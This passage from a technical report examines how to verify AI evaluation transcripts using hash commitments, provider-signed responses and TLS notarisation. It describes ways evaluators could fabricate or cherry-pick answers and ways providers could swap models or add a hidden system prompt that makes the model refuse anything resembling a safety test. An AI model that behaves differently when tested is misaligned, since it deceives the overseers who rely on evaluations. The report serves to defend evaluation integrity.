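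In the 10-of-200 dispute, outsiders could then hash the released copy, check that the hash matched the name in the transcript, and rerun the 200 prompts. This works best if the provider served the model deterministically, so that the same input and settings always gave the same output. If the escrowed model reproduced ten long answers word for word, it would be hard to argue that an evaluator without access to the weights had invented them. If it did not, the evaluator might have lied, or the provider might have served another model or left a filter out of the escrowed copy.

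This proposal is only an outline. It has no named escrow holder, and somebody would have to decide when openly available models had overtaken an old one. A safety dispute may need an answer within weeks, while the release could be years away. The holder of the copies would also be an obvious target for thieves.

### One hash for 200 transcripts

After the run, the evaluator could commit to all 200 transcripts as a single file, but it would then have to reveal all of them or none. With a Merkle tree it can reveal them one at a time. For each transcript tᵢ it draws a separate random value rᵢ and computes

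hᵢ = H(tᵢ ‖ rᵢ)

It then combines these hashes in pairs, as a transparency log does, and publishes the final value R, called the root, along with the number of transcripts.

A tree of eight transcripts is enough to show how the check works. Write h₁₂ for H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈ for the hashes that cover the first and last four transcripts. To prove that transcript 3 is in the tree, the evaluator hands over t₃, r₃ and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The reader computes:

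1. h₃ = H(t₃ ‖ r₃)
2. h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
3. h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
4. R′ = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

If R′ equals the published R, the evaluator had already fixed transcript 3 when it published the root. For 200 transcripts, the extra hashes take up 256 bytes. Their number grows with the logarithm of the number of items, as *PrivaDE* (2025) sets out, so doubling the number of transcripts adds one hash. The order of hashing also ties each transcript to its place, a property that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) calls positional binding. An evaluator asked for transcript 7 therefore can't produce transcript 3 instead.

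Hashing each transcript with its own random value keeps the other transcripts private when one is disclosed. The reader of transcript 3 also receives h₄, the hash for transcript 4. Without a random value in that hash, they could guess the text of transcript 4 if it were a stock refusal to a well-known prompt, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

### Picking transcripts at random

An evaluator may want to keep most of its transcripts private, and comparing each one with the provider's log takes work. It can let a public random source choose which ones to open. Suppose the evaluator has invented 10 of its 200 transcripts, publishes R, and a beacon then picks 60 for checking. The first invented transcript has a 140 in 200 chance of being among those left closed. If it is, the second has a 139 in 199 chance, and so on:

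P(no invented transcript picked) = 140/200 × 139/199 × … × 131/191 ≈ 0.026

If an evaluator invented 10 of 200 transcripts, a random sample of 60 would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and would include three on average. With a sample of 20, the chance falls to about 66 per cent. If the evaluator invented only one transcript, a sample of 60 would include it just 30 per cent of the time.

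Random selection is useful when any of the items could be false, for instance when the evaluator publishes only its totals. If the argument is about ten particular answers, the reader should have those ten checked instead.

nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, a draft, describes a service that works along these lines. For a batch of more than 20 items and a chosen fraction of 0.30, it would pick exactly 60 out of 200 by shuffling the list with the next number from drand, a beacon that produces one every three seconds. Anyone can repeat the shuffle and get the same 60. According to an earlier draft, nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, predicting the number would require compromising several of the organisations that run drand. The service cannot force anyone to open the chosen items, but everybody can see which ones are missing. One flaw is that it hashes the files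 without a random value, so outsiders could guess predictable transcripts.

The random number must be generated after the commitment and outside the evaluator's control. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking AI computations spread over many computers, derives its number by hashing together the roots that all the participants have posted. A lone evaluator could not safely derive the number from its own root, because it could keep changing one random value and recomputing R until the selection missed all ten invented transcripts. That would take about 39 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.026), which a computer can make in a moment.

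An evaluator could try the same trick with a beacon by submitting its transcripts repeatedly. With a new draw every three seconds, 39 attempts would take about two minutes. The nocherry service reports how many commitments each signing key has made in the past hour and month, so a reader might notice the repeated attempts, but the evaluator could hide them by switching keys, since anyone can create a new one.

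The nocherry draft also wrongly claims that including the beacon's number in a receipt limits backdating to about three seconds. Old beacon numbers are public, so a dishonest server could copy one into a new receipt. The number shows only that the server made the receipt after the beacon published that number. The draft's advice to lodge each commitment with several servers protects better against backdating, provided that readers ask for more than one receipt.

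### Who wrote the record

When the evaluator opens a transcript it invented, the hash matches because the evaluator committed to that same transcript. A commitment proves when somebody fixed a record, but it doesn't prove who produced it. The 97 per cent is therefore the chance that the sample includes an invented transcript, which is different from the chance that anyone detects the invention.

An invented transcript can be exposed only if something independent, such as the provider's log, contradicts it. If the log could expose only five of the ten invented transcripts because the provider had already deleted the entries for the others, the chance of exposure would fall from 97 to about 84 per cent. With no log, it would be zero. The provider must also want to report the discrepancy. It would have little reason to do so if a friendly evaluator had replaced ten harmful answers with harmless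 ones.

A countersignature from the provider can close much of this gap, as long as the provider gives it before the evaluator reveals its findings:

1. After the run, the evaluator sends the provider R, the request identifiers and the random values, but not its scores.
2. The provider finds the exchanges in its own log and rebuilds the tree from them.
3. If it arrives at the same root, it signs: s = Sign(sk, R ‖ 200 ‖ time).
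4. The evaluator publishes its findings with s.

If the evaluator had invented ten answers, the root the provider computed from its own records would differ from the evaluator's, and the two sides could compare individual hashes to find exactly where they disagreed. If the roots match and the provider signs, the provider can no longer claim that the evaluator made the answers up. The provider has to rebuild the tree before signing, because signing a root it hasn't checked only adds another timestamp.

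The timing matters because a provider that already knows about the ten harmful answers has a reason to refuse to countersign. A provider asked before it sees the scores could still search its log for embarrassing answers, but it would have to refuse before anyone had accused it of anything, and the evaluator could report the refusal. A single refusal would be harder to explain if the provider routinely countersigned every customer's records.

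A provider that won't sign anything for evaluators could still publish a root of its own log at regular intervals. If its records and the evaluator's later differed, a reader wouldn't know which side had lied, but would know that neither had altered its records after the dispute began. These measures don't help if the two sides collude, and even a genuine countersignature doesn't establish which model answered.

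### Commitments that nobody opens

Another weakness of commit-reveal is that an evaluator can make many commitments and open only the one it likes. For example, it could commit to 201 predictions, one for each possible number of harmful answers from 0 to 200, and after the test open the one that came true, which would have a genuine hash and timestamp.

A developer can also commit to many test plans and reveal only one that succeeded. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer commits to 20 versions of the test and runs them all, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, assuming the results are independent. PRML's developer admits that his format cannot prevent this selective disclosure. He suggests publishing each plan before the run, having an outside registrar number the plans in sequence, or lodging them with an existing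 registry.

The most complete answer is a public registry that lists every commitment under the evaluator's verified name, with a date by which the evaluator must open it or explain why not. The entries need not reveal the plans, and falsify's registry already has a sealed option that publishes only the hash and the timestamps. A reader who saw one opened commitment and 19 overdue ones would know to give the result less weight. The registry must verify names because an evaluator could otherwise register each attempt under a different one.

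A registry can't record a test that nobody registers, so it depends on readers refusing to rely on unregistered results. PRML's developer will stop developing the format and only maintain it if, by 1 February 2027, nobody requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses the format, or builds it into a larger evaluation framework.

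## Responses signed by the provider

If a provider signs each response as it sends it, the evaluator has its evidence before either side knows how the evaluation will turn out. A complete signature would cover five things:

s = Sign(sk, n ‖ time ‖ model name ‖ H(request) ‖ H(response))

The evaluator chooses the nonce n, and the provider alone holds the private key sk. A reader checks s the same way as a relay's receipt, but with the provider's public key. Because the provider signs the response, the reader doesn't have to trust a relay.

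Signing is easy for a single message between two computers. It gets harder when software reformats the data in transit, responses arrive a few words at a time, or intermediaries rewrite the messages.

### How AEX signs a response

AEX, which Guan published in March 2026, is designed to handle these complications. Most AI services exchange requests and responses in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. AEX adds a field to the request that asks for a signature and a field to the response that contains it. The other fields stay the same, so existing software should keep working. The client can also mark the signature as required, and a service that can't sign should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Guan calls the signed object an attestation, but an ordinary key can sign it without special hardware.

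For a response that arrives in one piece, it works like this:

1. Both sides put the JSON into a canonical form, which fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written. The values 1 and 1.0, for example, come out the same.
2. The provider hashes the request: q = H(tag ‖ canonical(request, binding mode, n)). The tag is a fixed label that stops anyone from passing off the hash of one kind of object as the hash of another.
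3. It hashes the response in the same way: a = H(tag ‖ canonical(response)).
4. It signs an object that contains both hashes and the nonce: s = Sign(sk, tag ‖ canonical(q, a, n, …)).

The reader finds the public key at a fixed address on the signer's website. Anyone can publish a key, so the reader must also decide whose keys to trust.

The "binding mode" in step 2 determines how much of the request the signature covers. A gateway may add a harmless tracking number, for instance, and under the strictest mode that would make the check fail. AEX therefore offers three modes:

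- **Full** covers the whole request.
- **Exclude** covers everything except the top-level fields that the client names.
- **Include** covers only the top-level fields that the client names. It also records which of them were absent, so that a gateway can't quietly add one that the client left out.

In an evaluation, the client is the evaluator, so the evaluator makes this choice. An evaluator that covered only the messages could later misreport the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Readers would at least know which mode the evaluator chose, because they need that information to recompute q, and they should insist on the full mode.

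AEX also falls slightly short of the five-part statement above. It makes the nonce and the time of signing optional. Guan's sample signatures have no separate field for the model name, so they cover the name only as part of the request or response.

### Detecting a missing chunk

Chatbots usually stream a response in chunks of a few words. If the provider simply signed each chunk, someone could drop one and leave the remaining signatures valid. AEX links the chunks in a hash chain instead. Write Cᵢ for chunk number i, and e for the hash of the request as the provider finally ran it, which equals q if nobody changed the request:

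hᵢ = H(tag ‖ i ‖ canonical(Cᵢ))

v₀ = H(tag ‖ q ‖ e)

vᵢ = H(vᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ)

The provider signs the last v. Suppose a response has three chunks, "You must", "not" and "mix them." The provider computes v₁, v₂ and v₃ and signs v₃. The evaluator then deletes the second chunk, so that the answer reads "You must mix them." A reader who checks the shortened version computes:

1. v₁ = H(v₀ ‖ h₁), as before
2. h₂′ = H(tag ‖ 2 ‖ canonical("mix them.")), because this chunk now comes second
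3. v₂′ = H(v₁ ‖ h₂′)

The chain now ends at v₂′, which does not match the signed v₃. Finding chunks that would make the two match is infeasible. The check also fails if someone adds a chunk or swaps two.

The signature comes with the last chunk, so cutting off the end of a response also removes the signature. To limit what is lost when a connection drops, the provider can also sign some of the intermediate values, which Guan calls checkpoints. With a checkpoint at v₂, the evaluator could still prove that the first two chunks came from the provider.

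### When an intermediary changes the text

Under AEX, an intermediary that rewrites a request signs a receipt linking the request's hash, q, to the hash of the rewritten request. If several intermediaries make changes, their receipts must form an unbroken chain from q to e. Receipts for rewritten responses work the same way, starting from the provider's signature on its original response. A rewritten response can't have checkpoints, because a checkpoint covers part of the original stream, which the client didn't receive.

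The receipts show who changed the text and in what order, but not what they changed. If a gateway had added "answer as a criminal would" to the evaluator's prompts, a reader would learn only that the gateway had altered them. The reader could check the altered request against e if the gateway later disclosed it, but the gateway could refuse.

Signatures would be more decisive against dishonest resellers, because a reseller that answers with a cheaper model cannot produce the official provider's signature on that answer. An audit of resellers cited by Guan found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers. Tests that infer the model from its answers did not confirm the advertised model on 45.83 per cent of the endpoints the audit evaluated.

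Guan built a prototype and ran it 100 times across five scenarios, and every run ended in a successful check. An unstreamed exchange took a median of 2.3 milliseconds, including 0.5 milliseconds to check the signature. The slowest check, of a streamed response that an intermediary had repackaged, took 1.5 milliseconds. The tests ran on one computer, with a simulator in place of the AI model. The cryptography clearly takes little time, but nobody has yet reported how AEX performs across a real provider's data centres.

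### Certifying whole conversations

AEX signs one exchange at a time. A court may need a whole conversation, including the answers that a user regenerated or deleted. VCT, which Xing and colleagues published in June 2026, is built for that purpose. The provider and the user both sign the state of the user's entire account:

1. VCT hashes each prompt and response together with the hash of the previous pair: pᵢ = H(pᵢ₋₁ ‖ prompt ‖ response ‖ model settings ‖ files ‖ time).
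2. If the user regenerates an answer or edits an earlier prompt, a new branch starts at that point and the old one stays. The final hashes of all the branches form a Merkle tree, whose root stands for the conversation.
3. The roots of all the conversations form a second tree, and its root R stands for the account.
4. After every change, the provider signs the new root and sends it with the hashes needed to check it. The user's device verifies that only the expected part of the account has changed, and signs the same root. Each signature has the form s = Sign(sk, "ACCOUNT_STATE" ‖ R ‖ time).

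When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a hash of the old root and the time of deletion. The text can then be removed while a record that the conversation existed remains. A user's devices can also compare their signed roots. If the provider has shown them different histories, the two signed roots prove it.

To share an excerpt, the user picks prompt-and-response pairs, and the provider supplies proof that they belong to the signed account. The provider then joins the pairs into a separate chain, and both sides sign its last hash. The recipient needs only the excerpt and the two signatures. Later deletions in the original conversation don't affect the excerpt.

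This way of sharing suits a private user better than an evaluator. The new chain has no link to the pairs the user left out, so an evaluator could share a harmful answer and omit the earlier turn that told the chatbot to play a criminal. The provider also sees the selection before signing it, and might refuse to sign.

An evaluator would do better to publish the evidence from step 4, which the provider handed over before any dispute. Each pair in that evidence contains the hash of the previous pair, so a reader can tell if an earlier turn is missing. Xing and colleagues don't require the user's device to keep this evidence, so the evaluator would have to save it.

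The user's signature gives the provider some protection in return. One threat Xing and colleagues set out to counter is a user who frames the provider by disclosing conversations selectively. If an evaluator ran 2,000 exchanges in one account and published 200, the provider would hold the evaluator's signature on a record of all 2,000. An evaluator could still hide the other 1,800 by running them in a second account.

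Xing and colleagues measured a Python prototype on a PC, leaving out the network and the AI model. An update took about 0.3 milliseconds in an almost empty account. With 100 conversations, an update took about 7 milliseconds and merging changes from several devices took 18.5. In their most realistic test, with 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes of text per exchange, an update took about 9 milliseconds and creating or checking a shared excerpt took 1.5. The hashes and signatures added 0.9 per cent to the stored text. The prototype recalculates more than it needs to, so a better implementation should be faster.

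VCT would be more work for a provider than AEX because it changes how the provider stores, deletes and synchronises conversations, whereas AEX adds a field to each response. VCT also lacks AEX's receipts for intermediaries. AEX is the better fit for an evaluator that sends 200 separate prompts through an API, while VCT makes more sense for long conversations in a consumer app.

### Proposals for a standard

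Signatures would be easier for evaluators to use if all providers signed in the same format. Several people posted proposals in 2026 as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can post a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. The two described here are individual submissions that the IETF has not adopted.

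Flores (2026), in *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes that providers sign their models' answers, much as email domains sign messages so that recipients can spot forgeries. Each signature would cover the exact text of the answer, the model name, the provider's name and the time. A separate signed register would list each provider's keys, its official web addresses and the models it may serve.

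Providers would also declare in the register whether they sign every response. If a provider declares that it does, any unsigned response under its name would count as invalid. Otherwise, anyone could alter a response, remove its signature, and present it as one the provider had not signed.

The seal doesn't cover the prompt, which is a serious gap for evaluation. An evaluator could ask a harmless question, receive the signed answer "Yes, that is safe", and publish it as the reply to a question about mixing bleach and ammonia, and the signature would still be valid. Flores acknowledges that the draft doesn't tie responses to requests.

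A second draft, *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), has nearly the opposite gap. It proposes a receipt for the decision to let a request through to a model or block it. The receipt contains a hash of the request and the model name, but nothing about the answer. It could help show that the evaluator's 200 prompts reached the service, but not what came back. Chueayen, who works for Aqta Technologies, also mentions three related drafts, two on the actions of AI agents and access control, and one on models that run inside enclaves.

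| Proposal | Who signs | Request | Response | Model name | Time | Nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEX (Guan) | Provider or trusted gateway | All or chosen fields | Yes | Only as part of the request or response | Optional | Optional |
| VCT (Xing and colleagues) | Provider and user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Among the model settings |
| Provenance seal (Flores) | Provider | No | Yes, text only | Yes | Yes | No |
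| Decision receipt (Chueayen) | Whoever allows or blocks the request | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### What signatures would settle

Suppose the provider in the 10-of-200 dispute had used AEX in full mode, and the evaluator had published its ten harmful answers with their signatures. The provider could no longer claim that the evaluator wrote or edited them. It would have to argue that somebody stole its key, a much more damaging claim that outsiders could investigate. An ordinary HTTPS connection does not provide this non-repudiation. A judge or a newspaper reader could check the signatures without the provider's logs.

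The evaluator must have saved the complete JSON responses, because the signature can't be verified from text copied from a chat window. The evaluator can also use the latest number from a randomness beacon as the nonce, which shows that the response was signed after that number was published.

The signature does not show which weights produced the answer. Xing and colleagues include the model name in every record and Flores gives it a separate field, but in both cases the provider fills it in. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about the identity of the deployed model among the threats from companies that run AI systems, and a company willing to do that can sign a record containing a false model name.

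Flores argues that the signature still changes the provider's position, because the provider can deny an unsigned false claim, while a signed one is "a durable, attributable artifact". If a former employee later revealed that a smaller model had been answering, customers would already have signed proof of what the provider had told them. That should deter some providers, but it doesn't help anyone detect the substitution.

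Hidden instructions are a similar problem. The evaluator's request doesn't contain the provider's own system prompt, so a provider could add "refuse anything that looks like a safety test" to that prompt and still sign every response honestly. A signature on each published answer also doesn't show how many others the evaluator left out.

### Why providers don't sign

No major provider appears to sign its responses in this way. Flores wrote in August 2026 that no provider he knew of did so, and that nobody was running the register he proposes. His software for checking seals comes with a mock provider because there are no real ones to test it on. Xing and colleagues also write that existing platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model generated. Neither Flores nor Xing and colleagues report surveying providers, so they may have missed a smaller service.

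The measurements make it unlikely that computing cost is the reason. Four other explanations deserve more attention.

Liability is probably the most important concern for the provider. Anyone who sues the provider over an answer can use the signed copy as evidence. People might also mistake the signature for a guarantee that the answer is true. Flores advises software makers to present a valid signature as showing who sent the answer, not that the answer is correct or safe.

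Signing would also protect providers by letting them disown forgeries. This protection is weak in practice because most people share screenshots, and a missing signature on a screenshot doesn't prove it was forged. A provider that would admit to its answers anyway loses little by signing. Other providers benefit somewhat from being able to deny an embarrassing answer, and a reader can fairly think less of them for that.

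Privacy is a weaker objection, because the provider can give the signature to the customer without publishing anything. If a signed object leaks without its text, an outsider could use the hash to confirm a guess at a short prompt. Guan recommends nonces to make such records harder to link, but AEX returns the nonce inside the signed object, so anyone who sees the whole object can include it in each guess. Chueayen sensibly advises treating the hash of a request as potentially personal data. Customers who store their prompts and answers already have to protect much more revealing material.

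**Key management** is harder, though providers already look after the keys for their HTTPS connections. The signing key would have to be available wherever the provider answers requests, and anyone who stole it could forge any answer. Chueayen points out that a key stolen years later also casts doubt on receipts from before the theft, since the thief can backdate forgeries. An evaluator can guard against this by combining its signed responses in a Merkle tree and having the root timestamped soon after the test. If the key is stolen later, the timestamp shows that the signatures existed before the theft.

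Old keys must also remain valid for checking. Under Flores's rules, marking a key as retired invalidates every seal made with it, including those from before the retirement. He intends this for stolen keys, not routine replacement. But a provider could invalidate the seals on embarrassing answers by declaring its key stolen. Readers would need independent evidence of the theft, or a rule that seals stay valid if an outside party timestamped them before the key was retired.

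The best reason not to sign everything is that users would lose deniability. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. If someone steals and publishes such a conversation today, the user can at least say it is fake. A provider's signature would remove that defence, and under VCT the user would have signed the record too. Xing and colleagues note that deniability is a desirable feature of some secure messaging systems, whereas VCT needs records that users cannot deny.

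Evaluators don't share this problem, because they want people to believe their transcripts. AEX signs only when the client asks, so a provider could offer signatures to API customers and leave private chats unsigned. However, if only evaluators asked for signatures, the provider could single out their requests, as it could with a relay that carried only evaluations. Signing on request would work much better if many ordinary businesses used it too, for instance to keep records of the advice their software received.

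## Notarised connections that need no help from the provider

If the provider won't sign its responses, the evaluator can use a third party called a notary, and the provider doesn't have to change anything. The notary helps run the evaluator's side of the HTTPS connection and afterwards signs a statement about what passed over it. Unlike a relay, the notary can't read the traffic.

Dan Smidt proposed the idea on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013, according to TLSNotary (2025), the open-source project that grew out of his post. Most people then had to buy bitcoins through a central exchange, and proof of what a bank's website showed could help strangers trade directly. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' DECO protocol offered similar proofs for any website that runs standard TLS, without special hardware. A lab at the Ethereum Foundation rebuilt TLSNotary in 2022 and archived the older versions because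 of a security flaw, according to TLSNotary's *Introduction*. People now call such methods "web proofs" or "zkTLS".

### Splitting the key

An evaluator can forge an ordinary HTTPS recording because its computer holds the traffic key. TLSNotary gives the evaluator and the notary one share of the key each. They use multi-party computation (MPC), a technique that lets two computers calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In simplified form, it works like this:

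1. The evaluator picks a secret number a and the notary picks b. The evaluator connects to the provider's server and sends X = g^a × g^b = g^(a+b).
2. The server replies with Y = g^y, its certificate and its usual signature. The evaluator computes Y^a and the notary computes Y^b. Multiplied together, these give g^(y(a+b)), the same secret that the server gets from X^y. The two use MPC to turn their halves into shares of the traffic key, k = k₁ ⊕ k₂, where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Neither share reveals anything about k.
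3. They encrypt the request together. The evaluator supplies the text, and the notary sees only the encrypted result.
4. The server returns C = Enc(k, response). The evaluator passes C to the notary.
5. Only now does the notary release its share, k₂. The evaluator computes k and reads the response.
6. The evaluator commits to the parts of the request and response, and proves to the notary that these commitments match the encrypted traffic. The notary signs the commitments, along with one to the server's identity.

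The order of steps 4 and 5 protects against forgery. Once the evaluator knows k, it can encrypt any sentence, but by then the notary already has C. The evaluator can't send the notary a false C in step 4 either, because without k it can't make a record that passes TLS's authentication check.

A dishonest evaluator could still claim a false key, chosen so that the same encrypted record decrypts to a different answer. The evaluator must therefore also give a zero-knowledge proof that its key came from the recorded handshake. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it.

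According to TLSNotary, the notary can observe the time of the session, the length of the requests and responses, the number of round trips and the type of encryption. The notary doesn't learn which server the evaluator contacted. To the server, the connection looks like an ordinary one from the evaluator's own computer, so the provider can't easily single out notarised tests, although it may still recognise the evaluator's account.

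### Hiding the API key

Every request to an AI service contains the evaluator's API key, and anyone who obtained the key could run up charges on the account. The evaluator commits to the parts of the request separately, so it can reveal the model name, settings and all the messages while keeping the key hidden. TLSNotary's *Notarization* describes how the notary signs these commitments without seeing the text.

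A reader then makes four checks:

- the notary's signature is valid;
- the certificate belongs to the provider's web address and leads back to a recognised certificate authority;
- the published text matches the signed commitments;
- nothing is missing except the API key.

The last check matters because an evaluator could use the same feature to hide an instruction to play a criminal, though a reader could still see that part of the request was missing. Readers should be suspicious of any gap except the one where the API key belongs.

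### A notary on the network path

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (April 2026) presented a faster alternative in which the evaluator holds the whole key. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic between the evaluator and the server and records all of it, but cannot decrypt it. Afterwards, the evaluator proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind that session's handshake, that the traffic keys follow from that secret, and that the recorded responses pass the authentication check under those keys.

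Unlike the basic relay, a proxy notary would need the evaluator's help to forge an answer, since it doesn't have the key.

The weak point is the network between the notary and the server. A dishonest evaluator might divert that traffic to its own machine, for instance by tampering with the internet's address system. The machine passes the handshake on to the real server, so the certificate and signature are genuine. The evaluator then encrypts a harmful answer with k, and the machine sends it to the notary in place of the real one. This attack fails if the notary holds half of the key, because the evaluator doesn't know k in time to encrypt the fake answer.

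Proxy mode also makes the test easier to spot, because the provider sees the notary's IP address. Many web services block data-centre addresses. TLSNotary recommends the joint-key mode when much depends on the result.

### What it costs in time and data

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compared the two modes with a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response over three simulated home and mobile connections:

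| Connection | Joint key | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 5G mobile | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The joint-key mode is slower mainly because the evaluator must upload about 30 megabytes of cryptographic material before contacting the server. On a 5-megabit connection, the upload takes about 52 seconds. The evaluator and the notary also exchange messages about 40 times during the handshake, so a distant notary adds delay.

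Notarising the 10-of-200 evaluation one prompt at a time would take about 48 minutes on cable or 12 minutes on fibre, plus the time the model takes to answer. The uploads would total about 6 gigabytes. This is easily manageable for 200 prompts but would be a serious burden for a benchmark with 100,000.

Long responses add little time to a session if the evaluator reveals them in full. In the method described in TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), the evaluator shows the notary the whole response, so it can hand over the key for that direction of traffic and skip most of the zero-knowledge work. Over cable, a session in joint-key mode took about 14.5 seconds whether the response was 1 kilobyte or 51. If even one byte of the response stayed hidden, the 51-kilobyte session took 17.4 seconds. The faster method suits evaluations because the API key is in the request, not the response,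 and the evaluator usually wants to publish the response. The evaluator should first check that the response's headers don't contain account details it needs to keep private.

Streaming is harder to accommodate because TLSNotary normally waits for the whole encrypted response before decrypting any of it, to save work (TLSNotary, 2025). The evaluator can still request a streamed answer but can't read the words as they appear. This makes little difference in an automated test, though it would bother a person chatting with the model.

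Time is also limited because the server closes connections that take too long, so TLSNotary does much of the joint computation before the evaluator connects.

A bigger practical worry is that TLSNotary, according to its introduction, supports only TLS 1.2, the version before the current one. *TLSNotary*, the roadmap from the development lab PSE, listed support for TLS 1.3 as paused in May 2026. If a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, even for ordinary security reasons, evaluators could no longer notarise its responses this way. A computer that offers only TLS 1.2 may also stand out, despite the claim that the connection looks ordinary. The next generation of encryption, designed to resist quantum computers, raises a similar difficulty. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, calls running such handshakes inside the joint computation an unsolved problem.

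### VET: when the person running the agent is the suspect

The closest published test for AI evaluation is in *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper on AI agents that manage money or settle disputes. These agents usually send requests to a model at a company such as Anthropic, while a separate host runs the software around the model. The host could invent a decision and attribute it to the agent. The paper cites reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

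Like the host, an evaluator sends requests to another company's model and reports the responses. Grigor and colleagues assume that the model's provider behaves correctly but that the host is malicious and may replace the model, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, or publish only the ones it likes.

The VET system starts with a public file called an Agent Identity Document. It lists the model, the web address that serves it, the notary's public key, and the hashes of two small programs. One program turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the response. The hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so the host can't change anything in it without detection.

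To check an output, a reader verifies the notary's signature on the session, then confirms that the request and response fit the two programs and that the second program extracts exactly the claimed output. An evaluator could use the same arrangement to show that it didn't cut a refusal out of an answer when converting the raw response into a readable transcript.

The researchers tested this with TLSNotary in joint-key mode, using 500-byte requests and 1-kilobyte responses. A notarised call to Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model took 2.93 seconds and a direct call took 0.90 seconds, a ratio of 3.25 that the researchers round to three. A notarised call to the smaller 3-billion-parameter model took 2.69 seconds, which supports their point that the added time depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

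Conversations are harder because an AI service normally keeps no memory between requests, so the client resends the whole history each time. With messages of this size, the request in round n contains 1.5n − 1 kilobytes of text. The request in round 32 contains 47 kilobytes, and all 32 requests total 760 kilobytes, although the conversation itself is only 48 kilobytes.

The notary also has to prepare in advance for a fixed amount of data. When Grigor and colleagues used one long connection for the whole conversation, setup took 9.8 seconds for six messages, and the notary could not handle more. They then used a new connection for each message and prepared the next connections while the model was still answering. This cut the initial setup to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 rounds. Their notary's limit of 64 kilobytes in each direction would have stopped the conversation after about 43 rounds.

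| Model | Direct call | Through an enclave relay | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s (3.35 times direct) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s (3.67 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s (1.93 times) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s (7.89 times) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s (6.70 times) |

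Mistral 8B's first message took 1.59 seconds here, compared with 2.93 seconds in the single-call test, probably because the table leaves out the initial setup.

The paper's main claim is that notarising typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd message, it took more than three times as long for four of the five models. However, the direct times come from a single short message. A direct call with 47 kilobytes of history would presumably take longer, so the ratios for the 32nd message are probably somewhat too high.

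The claim does hold for a whole conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, the default model. Thirty-two direct calls at 1.80 seconds each would take 57.6 seconds. A notarised 32-round session took 136.1 seconds with the notary running as ordinary software, about 2.4 times as long. With the notary inside an enclave, it took 152.0 seconds, or 2.6 times as long.

These tests ran on cloud machines with network links of several gigabits per second to a notary about 5 milliseconds away. An evaluator on a home connection should expect results closer to TLSNotary's. The responses were also short. One kilobyte is perhaps 150 words, much less than a current model might write for a plan or a piece of code. The researchers suggest having the agent summarise older messages to keep requests short, but this would change the conversation the evaluator is trying to test.

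Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that publishes proof of each decision. It is a working example of notarised answers from a commercial model, but it isn't an evaluation. No published AI evaluation appears to have used notarised connections. TLSNotary is in use elsewhere and announced its first beta version in November 2026.

### A notary or an enclave relay?

An enclave relay is much faster than a notary. In the Oxford tests, the relay added at most about 20 per cent to the time of a direct call, while a notary added 15 to 80 per cent to the first message and more to later messages. VeriTrade fetches public market prices through an enclave relay and notarises its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain an API key and possibly private prompts. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with a notary and 4.2 seconds through the relay.

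The relay has to decrypt everything it forwards, including the API key, and the hardware has to keep that information from the relay's operator. A notary never receives that information in readable form. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) makes this argument about Peer, a payment service that moved from a proxy notary to an enclave. Peer says the move cut verification from about 30 seconds to under one second. TLSNotary admits that it isn't neutral and concedes that the enclave made a false signature harder to produce, but it objects that users' login details now pass through Peer's enclave.

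The objection matters less for an evaluator, which plans to publish most of the transcript and can cancel the API key after the test. The evaluator needs a record that readers believe, and an enclave relay may provide one at lower cost. Notarising is better if the prompts must stay secret, or if the provider might treat traffic from the relay differently.

Running the notary inside an enclave combines the two methods. The notary still receives only encrypted traffic, and the hardware makes it harder for the operator to misuse the signing key. In the 32-round sessions, adding the enclave increased the running time by about 12 per cent.

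### If the evaluator and the notary collude

A dishonest notary can give the evaluator its share of the key too early, or sign a record of a session that never took place, without breaking any cryptography. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that the proof from a session convinces only the party that took part in it. Everyone else has to trust that party's signature.

A regulator could therefore act as the notary while the evaluator runs its test, and would then not have to trust anyone else to confirm that the responses came from the server. Newspaper readers can't act as the notary, so they have to trust the regulator, university or standards body that does. An evaluator could even set up a notary under another name, so a valid signature from an unknown notary is very weak evidence of where the responses came from.

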